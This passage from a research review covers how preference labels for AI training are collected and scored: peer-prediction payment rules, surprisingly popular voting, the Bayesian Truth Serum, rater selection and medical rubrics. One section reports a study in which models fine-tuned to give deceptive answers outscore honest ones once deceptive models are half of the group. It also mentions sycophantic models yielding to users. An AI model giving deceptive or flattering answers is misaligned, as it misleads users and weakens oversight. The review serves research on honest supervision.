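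However, rankings by length are also transitive. The rule pays an average of 0.67 points per comparison if every rater picks the longer response, but only 0.43 if every rater judges quality and is right 90% of the time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that each rater has only one signal to report or distort.

Stochastically dominant peer prediction addresses a different weakness: most earlier rules guarantee only that honesty gives the highest average score. But if a platform drops everyone below a cutoff, raters care about their chance of clearing it. With correlated agreement over two questions, an honest rater can score as low as −1, while one who gives the same answer twice always scores 0. A rater who needs only to avoid a negative score is therefore safest giving the same answer twice without reading the questions.

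Zhang and colleagues set a stricter standard: honesty must give raters at least as good a chance of reaching the cutoff as any other strategy, whatever the cutoff. Their *enforced agreement* rule meets this standard for questions with two possible labels. The requester decides in advance how many of each label to count, say 50 of each in 100 questions. If a rater reports A 60 times, the software changes ten of those answers, chosen at random, to B. It then pays for plain agreement with a peer. Overusing the popular label no longer helps, because the software changes the excess answers to the other label.

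The guarantee assumes an honest peer who is more likely to report A when the rater saw A than when the rater saw B. This assumption is much weaker than requiring the rater to be in the majority. In simulations based on real labels, the rule also needed the smallest budget to get a given level of effort from raters. But if the longer response is A in 50 of 100 pairs, two raters who always choose the longer response will use each label 50 times and agree perfectly, and the software will not discount their agreement.

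Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) note in *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* that the usual guarantees treat a rater's information as a signal from a short list, but in practice people see much more and compress it into a label. The nurse, for example, knows that B is right and also that most people will miss it. Even under enforced agreement, the nurse can gain by reporting A here and using the spare B on a question where the nurse has no firm view.

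The payment rule in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) allows for richer information. Raters rank several responses, much as OpenAI's contractors did, and their pay rises with the number of pairs they put in the same order as a random peer. Ranking honestly gives a rater the best chance of reaching any given number of matches, even if some raters are more accurate than others. The theorem assumes that, given everything a rater knows, a peer is more likely to agree than disagree with each of their honest comparisons. This holds if everyone sees the same true order with some random error, but it fails on the alendronate question, where the crowd errs in one direction. A further result, that honesty pays better than coordinated alternatives, assumes that raters can't coordinate using some outside labelling of the responses, though length could serve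 as one.

Acyclic Peer Agreement, which Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025) propose in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, is at an earlier stage. Its model of raters covers both effort and honesty, and mirrors the assumptions that developers make when training reward models. The researchers want a rule under which honesty is an equilibrium, uninformative answers are not, and effort is rewarded. They "hope to prove" that Acyclic Peer Agreement meets these conditions, but have not yet done so.

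All these rules assume that raters care only about their pay, but a rater may instead want to influence the model, for instance on a political question. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) deals with people who have a stake in the outcome by adapting a classic auction method that charges each person for the effect of their report on everyone else. The adapted method limits what anyone can gain by misreporting, and the limit shrinks as the planner asks more questions. The proof assumes that honest choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

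### Raters who answer honestly anyway

Many raters may never think about these incentives. Two-thirds of the flat-pay players in the candy game were honest throughout, and a crowdworker paid a few cents per item has little reason to study the payment rule. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 rules for rewarding answers that nobody can verify and found limited and generally weak evidence that they make people more truthful. Most are so complex that respondents can't see how their answers affect their pay. Someone who doesn't understand a rule will neither respond to its incentive to be honest nor exploit its loopholes.

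This is a good reason to doubt that raters calculate equilibria. It is a weaker reason to doubt that they respond to being paid for plain agreement, which anyone can understand. Honest answers also don't guarantee private knowledge, since the crowdworker who picks the breakfast advice sincerely believes it.

Agreement checks can also remove knowledge even when every rater is honest. In pool 1, raters pick the familiar response 90% of the time. If a nurse who picks the better response 90% of the time joins them, the ordinary raters match a random peer on 82% of items, while the nurse matches one on 50%. A platform that drops everyone below 70% agreement after 100 items would keep nearly all the ordinary raters and almost certainly lose the nurse.

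None of these experiments collected preference labels under competing payment rules, so the size of either effect in real feedback work remains uncertain. Gao and colleagues used candy, *Carrot and Stick* reused sushi rankings that people had given for other reasons, and Zhang and colleagues simulated their raters' effort. A direct test would give nurses drug questions that most people get wrong, pay half the nurses a flat fee and the other half for matching a crowd, and compare how often each group reported the right answer.

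## Asking raters to predict what others will say

A nurse who judges the alendronate question usually knows that most people would take the tablet with food. When pay depends on agreement with other raters, that knowledge is a reason to give the wrong answer. A requester can instead use it by asking each rater which response is better and what share of the other raters will choose each one. The crowdworker picks the breakfast advice and expects nearly everyone to agree, while the nurse picks the other response and expects to be outvoted.

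### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose choosing the answer that gets more votes than people forecast. In an invented example, 70% of people say Florida is the US state closest to Africa and 20% say Maine, while the average forecast is 85% for Florida and 5% for Maine. The rule picks Maine, the correct answer, because Maine got 15 points more than forecast and Florida got 15 points less.

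Prelec and colleagues prove that giving confident people more weight can fail to produce the same result, even if everyone reasons perfectly. Their example uses two statements, that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (false) and that Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (true). In their model, each person has one private clue. People know how many would say yes if a statement were true and how many if it were false, but not whether it is true.

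| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Would say yes if the statement were true | 95% | 67% |
| Would say yes if it were false | 67% | 17% |
| Actually say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average forecast of yes votes | 81% | 42% |

The votes and confidence are identical for the two questions, but the correct answers differ. Only the forecasts distinguish them, because yes gets fewer votes than forecast for Philadelphia and more for Columbia. Nobody is certain whether yes is right, so every forecast falls between the share of votes yes would get if it were right and the share it would get if it were wrong. The actual share is one of those two. The rule can therefore pick the right answer even when that answer loses the vote, as long as an answer would get more votes if it were right than if it were wrong.

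The researchers tested the rule on 490 questions in seven studies, each with 20 to 51 people. It made 21% fewer errors than majority vote. On the questions where people also stated their confidence, it made 24% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

The gain varied a lot by subject. On state capitals, errors fell by 48%, but every statement named the state's largest city, which makes a shared mistake likely. On general knowledge, errors fell by only 14%. Only this study used crowdworkers from Mechanical Turk, and their average forecasts were between 40% and 60% for 81% of the questions, compared with 22% in the other studies. Perhaps the questions suggested no obvious answer, or the crowdworkers found forecasting hard and guessed an even split. Prelec and colleagues point out that uninformative forecasts like these move the result closer to the majority's answer.

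### How the Bayesian Truth Serum pays for honesty

The surprisingly popular rule combines answers but doesn't pay for them. Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, from 2004, is a payment rule built on the same two questions. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, write the score of a rater who gives answer k as

score = log(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α × Σⱼ x̄ⱼ log(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

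Here x̄ⱼ is the share of raters who gave answer j, yⱼ is this rater's forecast of that share, ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's forecasts for answer k, and α is a positive weight. The first term rewards an answer that is more common than people forecast. With the invented shares, and treating the average forecasts as geometric means, Maine scores log(20/5) = 1.39 and Florida scores log(70/85) = −0.19. The second term is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other, so it rewards people for forecasting what they believe.

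It is less obvious why the first term rewards an honest answer. The Philadelphia model gives these expected values for it when everyone else is honest and the crowd is large:

| | Answers yes | Answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Person whose clue points to yes | 0.01 | −0.55 |
| Person whose clue points to no | −0.14 | 0.32 |

A person whose clue points to no expects 71% of the others to say yes. If they were paid for agreement, they would do better to say yes too. But the serum pays for answers that are more common than people realize, and their clue makes them think no is one of those answers, so they earn more by answering honestly.

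The general argument uses Bayes' rule. Let w stand for the true shares of each answer in the population, and let s be the private signal of some other rater. Then

wₖ / P(k | s) = P(w | k, s) / P(w | s)

The left side is the actual share of answer k divided by the other rater's forecast of it. A rater's score in the serum is the logarithm of this ratio, averaged over raters. The right side is how much more probable the true shares become when someone who knows s also learns k. So giving an answer amounts to submitting a belief about w and receiving a logarithmic score for it. Because such scores favor honest beliefs, a rater does best to submit the answer that matches their own signal.

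This scoring rule makes honesty an equilibrium in a large crowd whose members share a prior. The requester doesn't have to know that prior, which removes one weakness of the camera method of Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser. The rule also stops rewarding unanimity. If all the raters choose the longer response and predict that everyone will, the ratio is 1 and the score is zero.

The serum still has a problem with signals that take little effort to observe but that raters perceive slightly differently. In the essay example, graders who honestly reported quality would average about 0.07 on the first term. If they all reported on the writing instead, which they perceive more reliably, they would average about 0.15. The serum rewards information about what other raters will report, and here the writing provides more of it than quality does.

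### Paying for what a careful rater adds

Kong and Schoenebeck designed their hierarchical mechanism for this problem. They assume that people who know more, or take more care, also know what less careful people would say. A grader who reads an essay for quality has seen its length and its writing on the way. Each grader reports their own judgment and can add the judgments that a quicker grader would have made. The pay is then

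pay = Σₘ αₘ × I(rater's reports; peer's report at level m | peer's reports at lower levels)

The levels m are length, writing and quality, αₘ is the payment per unit of information at each level, and I is shared information. At the top level, a grader earns only for information their reports give about a peer's view of quality that the peer's views of length and writing don't already give.

Suppose two of ten graders need 5 units of effort to judge quality and 2 to judge writing, and the other eight need 10 and 4. The cheapest prices that get the two efficient graders to judge quality are about 0.56 per unit of information for writing and 424 for quality. These graders then earn 5 for judging quality, which just covers their effort, and 1.86 for stopping at writing, which is less than the 2 units of effort it takes. The price for quality is so high because a careful grader adds only 0.0115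 units of information at that level. An error of 0.001 in estimating that figure would change a grader's pay by 0.42, so the requester would need a lot of data to pay fairly.

Another version of the mechanism uses forecasts so that it can work on a single question. People report what they know and forecast what raters at each level will say. They earn more for accurate forecasts and lose money if their forecasts differ from those of someone who reports the same knowledge. On the Africa question, a person who knows the answer is Maine can forecast both the informed answers and the guesses, but a person who guesses Florida can forecast only the guesses.

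Kong and Schoenebeck suggest a simple two-level application in which some graders get 15 seconds and others get as long as they need. A machine-learning model could also supply the quick judgments, which would resemble conditioning on a language model's answers. They report no experiment, and their central assumption would fail if, for example, the quick graders agreed to grade by the third letter of the third word, because a careful grader could not predict their answers.

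### Correcting for information that everyone shares

Forecasts can also correct an average. Suppose raters score an answer out of 10. Its friendly tone gives them all the impression that it deserves an 8, but their careful readings average 4, which is the correct score. Each rater gives equal weight to this shared impression and their own reading, so the average score is 6. Equal weighting is reasonable for one rater, but the average of a hundred scores combines a hundred separate readings with a single impression counted a hundred times.

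Asa Palley and Jack Soll studied this problem in 2019, and the same example shows how forecasts help. Each rater expects other people's careful readings to average about the score that rater thinks the answer deserves, and expects the common impression to pull those people's scores towards 8. The average forecast is therefore 7, halfway between 8 and the actual average of 6. Because the forecast is higher than the actual average, the requester can tell that the common impression is raising scores and that the average should be lowered. Lowering it by the gap of 1 gives 5, and lowering it by twice the gap gives the correct score of 4. The right amount depends on how much weight raters gave the common impression, which the requester may not know.

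The art studies in the 2017 paper show the same effect in real judgments. Art professionals and MIT graduate students judged the prices of 90 artworks. They knew that works costing more than $30,000 are rare, so most of them leaned towards low prices. The average professional had a 30% chance of putting a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule removed this bias by requiring only about 25% of the votes to call a work expensive.

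Lu and Kong (2023), in *Calibrating "Cheap Signals" in Peer Review without a Prior*, apply forecasts to scientific peer review, where a long proof may impress reviewers who haven't checked it. Each reviewer votes to accept or reject a paper and forecasts how another reviewer will vote. The paper's score is

(share who accept − expected share) / √(covariance of two reviewers' votes)

The forecasts give the expected share and the covariance. If some reviewers judge a proof by its length instead of reading it, the actual and expected shares both shift, and subtracting one from the other cancels the bias. Careless votes also shrink the difference and the square root by the same factor, so dividing the difference by the square root restores the scale.

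For example, suppose two papers each get two votes to accept and one to reject. For the first paper, the raters who accept forecast 90% acceptance and the one who rejects forecasts 80%, so the expected share is 89% and the score is −2.2. For the second, the forecasts are 60% and 40%, so the expected share is 50% and the score is 0.7. The second paper ranks higher because the actual share, 67% for both papers, is above what raters expected for the second and below what they expected for the first.

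In simulations with three and five reviewers, this score ranked pairs of papers at least as accurately as the average vote in every setting. The advantage was larger when superficial signals favored one paper and counted against the other. But the simulated reviewers were perfect Bayesians who adjusted their forecasts for the bias. The method also cannot correct a unanimous vote, which gets a score of plus or minus infinity. Three raters from pool 1, who follow familiarity 90% of the time, would be unanimous on 73% of items.

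### Scoring models by how well they predict other answers

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses a related idea to evaluate language models without an answer key. A separate model makes the forecasts, rather than the models being compared. The paper calls it the expert, although it can be far weaker than they are.

1. Several models answer a question. The procedure takes one answer as the source and another as the target.
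2. The expert estimates the probability of the target answer, first without seeing the source and then after reading it.
3. The source earns the increase in the logarithm of that probability. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.6, for example, earns log 3, or 1.10.
4. The procedure repeats this for every pair of answers and every expert, and adds up each model's earnings.

In a talk of the same title, Qiu, Carroll and Allen explain the intuition with a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 rotates as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. Most people say three, as did whoever set the problem for a US college admissions test in 1982, but the answer is four. Someone who knows this can predict that others will say three, but someone who says three will not predict that others will say four.

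The paper's first theorem covers models and experts that share a prior. Honest answers and honest probabilities are then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model or expert a higher average reward. A second theorem lets priors differ within limits. If there are enough participants and experts, drawn from the same population, no one can gain more than a small amount by being dishonest.

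In the main training experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly worked less well.

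Weak experts often did better than strong ones. Scores from an expert with half a billion parameters correlated with correctness at 0.19, but scores from one with 7 billion parameters correlated at −0.16. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert can work out much of the answer alone, so an honest source adds little. Results also depended on the subject. Across topics within a subject, average scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The last two figures are discouraging for rating work, much of which concerns facts and writing.

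The method can also reward whatever most participants do. With one expert, deceptive models outscored honest ones once they made up at least half of the group. With a much weaker expert, honest models still tended to score higher when half of the group was deceptive, and results were mixed when three of four models were deceptive.

The talk begins with a simpler scheme in which participants forecast one another directly. The scheme requires them to be honest, share a prior and reason perfectly, and Qiu and colleagues say that all three requirements would probably have to be dropped before anyone could use it to oversee powerful AI. The published method replaces assumed honesty with an incentive, but its first theorem keeps the shared prior. Someone who knows that nobody else has a piece of information also has no reason to reveal it. The speakers suggest using a group so large and varied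 that no one can be sure of being the only one who knows, though they call this more of a heuristic than a robust solution. They also propose adding people to the group.

Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian Truth Serum to train a small model not to give in to users' opinions. The model answered each true-or-false question 64 times, making a forecast each time, and they used the serum to score the answers against one another. The share of answers that changed under pressure from a user fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. But *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) reports that when language models vote on an answer, the surprisingly popular rule can do worse than a simple majority. A method that works with human crowds may therefore fail with models, and vice versa.

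### When forecasts mislead

The nurse's forecast helps only if the nurse knows how common the mistake is. Suppose 30% of raters are nurses who choose the correct response, B, and the rest choose A and forecast 10% for B. If the nurses forecast 20% for B, the average forecast is 13%, well below B's actual 30%, so B wins. If they think the answer is obvious and forecast 90%, the average is 34% and A wins. The rule still works in this crowd when nurses overestimate B's share by a lot, since B wins as long as they forecast less than 77%. But if only 10% of the raters are nurses, B loses if they forecast more than 10%.

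People tend to expect others to agree with them. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) cites a study that asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". Those who agreed predicted that 61% of other students would agree, and those who refused predicted that 30% would. Expecting agreement can be rational, because one's own answer is evidence about other people's. It becomes a problem when experts forget how unusual their knowledge is.

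Careless mistakes can also make the rule choose the wrong response. Raters in pool 1 reject the familiar response 10% of the time, whatever its quality. If they predict that only 5% will reject it, the unfamiliar response is surprisingly popular on every item, including those where it is worse.

On matters of taste, the surprisingly popular rule can also mislead a developer who wants to please the majority. If 30% of patients prefer a curt answer and the average forecast is 15%, the rule selects the curt answer, even though most patients want the kind one. The gap would still show that raters underestimate how many people like curt answers. The serum is better suited to taste because it rewards honest reports without assuming that one answer is correct, but it does assume that people with different tastes share a prior about how common each taste is.

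The most practical obstacle is the small number of raters. If three people judge a pair and forecast that 85% of raters will choose A, a single vote for B gives B 33%, well above the forecast 15%. The rule then picks the answer of any lone dissenter, and most lone dissents in a crowd like pool 1 are slips. *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) faced this problem when combining marks from three language models. Because the original rule assumes a large panel, it used a variant that adds up the models' predicted marks, and it treated the results as exploratory.

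In Chatbot Arena, each comparison gets a single vote, from the person who asked the question. MultiPref and HelpSteer3-Preference collect only three to five judgments per item. Getting 30 raters for each comparison without buying more labels would reduce MultiPref from 10,461 comparisons to about 1,400, and raters would also need to be paid for the extra time that forecasts take. McCoy and Prelec's statistical model could make smaller panels more useful, because it allows for noisy forecasts and estimates each person's expertise from their answers to many questions.

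### Forecasts and preference labels

No published study appears to have collected raters' forecasts of each other's answers alongside their preference labels and tested whether the forecasts improve a reward model. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), which studies incentives for preference raters, relies on planted questions instead. The art studies may come closest. Besides judging prices, participants gave each artwork a thumbs up or thumbs down and predicted how many professionals and students would give it a thumbs up. Prelec and colleagues left the thumbs ratings and these predictions out of their 2017 analysis.

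## How to collect first-hand knowledge from raters

In every feedback project, the choices of who judges, what to ask and whom to hire affect how much first-hand knowledge ends up in the data.

### When the person who asked also judges

The patient who asked about alendronate knows how bad the discomfort is, what they have already tried and whether a curt answer would put them off. A hired rater has to guess these things and may guess badly. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared outsiders' labels for the emotions in posts with the writers' own labels. Agreement (kappa) ranged from 0 to 0.45 for both people and language models, and the models did better on most emotions. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with prompts tailored to one user, because raters had to keep track of that user's constraints and judge from a perspective they might not share.

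PRISM and compar:IA, a public website run by the French government, both let people judge answers to their own prompts. On compar:IA, visitors put a question to two unnamed models, continue the conversation if they like, and vote for the model they prefer (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026).

| | InstructGPT | PRISM | compar:IA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the prompts | Mostly customers the raters never met | The raters | The raters |
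| Who judged | About 40 contractors | 1,396 people paid £9 an hour | Unpaid visitors without accounts |
| What the developer knows about them | Results of screening tests | A detailed profile, including their values in their own words | Almost nothing |
| What they recorded | Rankings of four to nine responses | Scores, plus a comment averaging 29 words | Votes and reactions to single messages |

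PRISM's raters wrote comments on what was good, bad or missing in a conversation, and these can convey knowledge that a score cannot. But comments are expensive to collect. Kirk and colleagues report that the task took 70 minutes on average, cost about £10.50 per person, and produced 8,011 conversations. compar:IA had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026 without paying anyone.

But some of those voters may not have needed an answer. Science, technology and education account for about 32% of the topics on compar:IA, which Termignon and colleagues think may reflect its use in schools. A student who types a question for a class exercise has no more stake in the answer than a contractor does. Before publication, the site also removes about 5% of conversations, and their votes, because they seem to contain personal data. This protects people's privacy, but it would also remove conversations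 such as a patient's description of their own illness. The site has no user accounts, so nobody can tell whether two dissenting votes came from the same person.

Companies that can follow users over time have another way to find careless votes. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing each user answers from two different models, A and B, where A is known to be better overall. They assume that

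P(user picks A's answer) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

where μ is how often people in general prefer A's answer, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone who judges carefully. If μ is 0.7, an attentive user picks A 70% of the time and a random clicker 50%. A user who picks A in 14 of 20 comparisons is then about five times as likely to be attentive as to be clicking at random. Cai and Li estimate η for each user and train only on labels from the attentive ones.

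The filter works best when users want similar things. If the weaker model writes shorter answers, and a patient who wants short answers carefully picks it 60% of the time, the filter would treat that patient as careless. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking their prompts into account, but they also show that little can be learned from the votes without outside information. A fully attentive user who prefers A 60% of the time votes for A exactly as often as a user who always prefers A but pays attention only 20% of the time and otherwise picks at random.

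People may also like being told they are right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how far responses in three datasets endorsed a claim the user had made. They then compared how often raters preferred the more agreeable response with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where users judge answers to their own prompts. It was 3.4 points among crowdworkers told to judge as if they had written the requests, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries.

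This looks like a drawback of letting askers judge, but the datasets contain different claims and responses. Across all claims, the crowdworkers favored agreement by 10.6 points and the Arena users by 8.6. Lambert notes that having someone else judge might reduce flattery but would make long conversations impractical, because the next turn has to wait for the judgment. A project could instead have the patient judge whether the answer met their need and a nurse judge whether it was correct.

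### Matching raters to questions

A project benefits from a nurse's knowledge of drugs only if it sends the nurse the drug questions. Systems such as HyPER choose between a person and a model, but a project also has to choose which person. Raters' descriptions of their own expertise can be unreliable, so the project can test raters on each topic and send them only questions on the topics they pass.

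Suppose a test has 20 questions and a pass mark of 17. A nurse who is right 90% of the time passes with probability 0.87, and someone who is right 70% of the time passes with probability 0.11. But if the test were drawn from the earlier example of 1,000 drug questions, where the obvious choice was right 95% of the time, a crowdworker who always made the obvious choice would pass with probability 0.98, more often than the nurse. If the obvious choice were wrong on half the test questions, this crowdworker would get ten right and fail. The main drawback of this approach is that someone who already has the knowledge must write the questions where the obvious choice is wrong.

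There is little evidence on whether matching raters to tasks in their specialty helps. Borgohain and Mariathas found that doctors disagreed about as often inside their specialty as outside it. But they had to infer each doctor's specialty from the cases that doctor had judged, and they describe their test as too weak to rule out an effect. The test also measured agreement rather than accuracy, and two specialists can disagree more than two generalists because they notice more.

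### Reasons and corrections

Written reasons give a developer something to check, but they may not improve a reward model. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected reasons for about 7,000 response pairs and found no overall gain. A model trained to write the rater's reason before naming the preferred response scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while one trained only to name the preferred response scored 90.0.

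The reasons helped slightly on the part of the test closest to the training data, distinguishing great chat answers from good ones, where they raised the score from 80.0 to 82.2. Most of the loss came in mathematics and coding. Wang and colleagues caution that the dataset was small and the reasons were written without a fixed structure. They tested only whether a model learns from imitating reasons. The experiment doesn't show how much it would help if a developer instead read the reasons, checked them against a leaflet and corrected the labels.

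*Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) found that adding reasons to preference data improved training, but language models wrote the reasons. A model trained on poor reasons won less than 1% of comparisons against one trained on correct and relevant ones. Reasons written by a model contain no one's first-hand knowledge, so the gain shows that explanations can help training, not that raters supplied anything new.

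Results for corrections are more promising. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), four raters highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons for each, and then chose the better response. This took 455 seconds per pair, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a plain choice, probably because raters spend most of the time reading the two long answers. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and the researchers trained it to prefer each new version to the previous one.

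Human judges gave the resulting model an Elo rating of 1634, compared with 1465 for a model trained on plain choices. With that gap, it would win about 73% of direct comparisons. The rating was still 1620 when training used only as many pairs as the plain choices supplied, so the gain didn't come just from having more pairs. The study was small, with 40 test prompts and an 8-billion-parameter model, and the confidence interval for the gap only just excludes zero.

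The rewriting may also have contributed more than the raters' knowledge. CH-Wang and colleagues did not test letting the language model choose which passages to fix. If that worked equally well, the raters would have contributed little that the model couldn't find without them. The raters agreed moderately on which response was better, with a kappa of 0.47, but hardly ever marked the same passages for the same reasons, which suggests that they contributed something individual. They may have noticed different flaws or had different tastes. Either way, a developer who kept only the flaws that several raters marked would lose nearly all of this information.

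Formats that yield several labels from one reading can look faster than they are when time is measured per label. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that letting people name their own criteria for judging robots was about 50% faster per label than asking for a single choice, but each person may not have finished sooner.

### Confidence, sources and declining to judge

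Raters can report the strength of a preference with one extra click, and this information can improve training. Wang and colleagues asked raters whether a response was slightly better, better or much better than the other. Counting a "slightly better" comparison once in training, a "better" one twice and a "much better" one three times raised a reward model's score from 91.5 to 92.7. Requiring larger reward gaps for stronger preferences produced no gain, so the benefit depends on how the developer uses the answers.

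However, a crowdworker may strongly prefer the long, kind answer while having no idea how alendronate works. Asking "How sure are you that the medical advice is correct?" would separate strength of preference from confidence, at least for people who know the limits of their knowledge. Asking for a source would help with those who don't, since a crowdworker who has to find the leaflet may change their mind. None of these experiments measured the effect of requiring a source, and it would add minutes to each judgment.

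Raters also need a way to say that they can't judge. PRISM offered "N/A" for qualities that were irrelevant to a conversation, which is different from being unable to judge them. Wang and colleagues let raters skip tasks they felt unable to rate, and fewer than 10% of the items ended up with fewer than three usable judgments. Raters who didn't skip had to pick a winner unless both responses were invalid. The researchers left out a tie option to make raters look harder for differences, but this may also have pushed some people without a view into giving one.

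Their next step shows why skipping matters. They averaged the three closest judgments on each item, then removed disputed items and items whose average was near zero. *HelpSteer3-Preference* filtered out disputed items in a similar way. Kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.878, although no rater had changed their mind. Suppose three crowdworkers score a pair −2, −2 and −1 in favor of the breakfast advice, and a nurse scores it +3 against. The procedure discards the nurse's judgment and keeps the item with the wrong response marked as the winner.

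If the crowdworkers had skipped the question, only the nurse's judgment would have been left. But a crowdworker who believes that pills should be taken with food sees no reason to skip it, and skipping costs money if the work is paid per completed item.

### How a rubric grades an answer

Experts can write a rubric that states what a good answer should contain, so that others can apply the experts' knowledge to answers the experts never saw. For example, OpenAI built HealthBench (2025) with 262 physicians, and it contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion has a positive or negative number of points, from −10 to +10, and that a response either meets it or doesn't.

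A nurse might write this rubric for the alendronate question:

| Criterion | Points | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends plain water and an empty stomach | +8 | Not met | Met |
| Recommends staying upright for half an hour | +7 | Not met | Met |
| Recommends seeing a doctor if the discomfort continues | +3 | Not met | Met |
| Acknowledges the discomfort kindly | +2 | Met | Not met |
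| Recommends taking the tablet with food | −9 | Met | Not met |
| Suggests lying down | −8 | Met | Not met |

A response's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by all the positive points available. B gets 18 out of 20, or 90%, and A gets −15 out of 20. Once the rubric exists, someone who has never heard of alendronate can grade a new answer, and so can a language model. GPT-4.1 does the grading in HealthBench, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that its grades matched doctors' grades about as well as doctors' grades matched one another.

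That is a modest standard. Borgohain and Mariathas cite agreement of 55% to 75%, both between doctors and between doctors and the model. In the judgments they analyzed, doctors disagreed only 22.5% of the time, which looks better, but they also marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two doctors marking at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a kappa of roughly 0.36.

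Those judgments also cover only 34 criteria, all of which apply to many conversations. Criteria written for a single case, such as the one about plain water, are more likely to contain private knowledge, but these figures don't measure how consistently doctors would apply them.

### Thirty criteria and a doctor's own answer

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a Chinese medical benchmark of 2,500 cases written by 141 physicians, with exactly 30 criteria for each case. About 42% of the criteria appear in only one case, and many of these name a drug, dose or laboratory threshold. Others, such as those on safety and clear communication, recur across many cases, and a model could largely predict them without a doctor.

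Physicians also answered 285 of the cases, and other physicians graded the answers. On average, the answers met only 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. The benchmark's main score is zero for any answer that meets fewer than ten criteria. The median answer met nine, so at least half would have scored zero.

One explanation is that the rubrics include knowledge that no single doctor remembers to write down. Most of the physicians who wrote and graded these answers were also still residents. But a rubric with 30 criteria favors long answers even if length isn't one of them. A doctor who gives the two instructions that matter will meet fewer criteria than a model that covers everything. Every criterion also counts equally, so leaving out a dangerous interaction lowers the score no more than leaving out a courtesy. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't reflect how serious an error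 is, and leave weights and penalties to future work.

### Whether a rubric creates a new shared prior

A criterion about plain water preserves what the nurse knows and applies it to every later answer about the drug. Psychiatrist C's rule about disclaimers would spread in the same way. If C added "States that the user is talking to an AI, not a professional" to a rubric, graders would probably agree on which responses met it, but their agreement would hide Psychiatrist A's view that a response doesn't need the sentence at all. A model trained on the rubric would learn to add the disclaimer everywhere, which would turn one clinician's outlook into a shared prior.

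Doctors can agree on whether a response meets a criterion even if the criterion doesn't belong in the rubric or has the wrong weight. Review by other experts is a partial safeguard. In ClinConsensus, a second physician checked every case, and senior clinicians audited about a fifth of those that remained after screening. HealthBench Professional, a successor to HealthBench based on clinicians' own uses of ChatGPT, had at least three physicians write and revise each example's rubric over three phases.

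Like majority voting, review can remove knowledge that only one expert has. A reviewer who has never treated the condition may delete a correct but unfamiliar requirement. Recording each criterion's author, reason and source would let a later reviewer check the claim about plain water against the leaflet and treat the claim about disclaimers as an open question.

### A checklist for scientists

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) studied raters who asked questions in their own area of expertise. Two scientists wrote 68 questions about their own papers and commented on a language model's answers. The team sorted the problems into 20 types of error, such as missing the main point or inventing a reference.

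The scientists and an AI developer reviewed the same answers. The initial list of 49 kinds of problem included 15 that only the scientists raised and 14 that only the developer raised. One answer described how engineers tested an array of microphones before using it. The developer noted that the answer lacked detail, while a scientist saw that it left out the main test, from which the team had learned most of its lessons about improving the array.

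Ten more scientists each asked 12 questions about three of their own papers. In a two-hour session, they commented freely on the answers, then went through a checklist based on the error types. Only one noticed invented citation details without help. With the checklist, eight did, according to the paper's table, although its text names only five. An author would know the reference is wrong but may not look at it until someone asks.

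The scientists had already found most of the ordinary mistakes without the checklist. Their free comments also revealed kinds of fabrication that the checklist didn't include, such as made-up equations and false technical claims. One answer described a diffractive optic as working by reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion, and a scientist in the field pointed out that it works by diffraction. A project that used only the checklist might have missed such errors.

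The scientists all saw the checklist second, so they may have found some of the extra errors because they were reading the answers again. A fairer test would have half of them reread the answers without the checklist. The sessions also took about ten minutes per answer, far longer than most rating jobs allow.

### From crowdworkers to specialists

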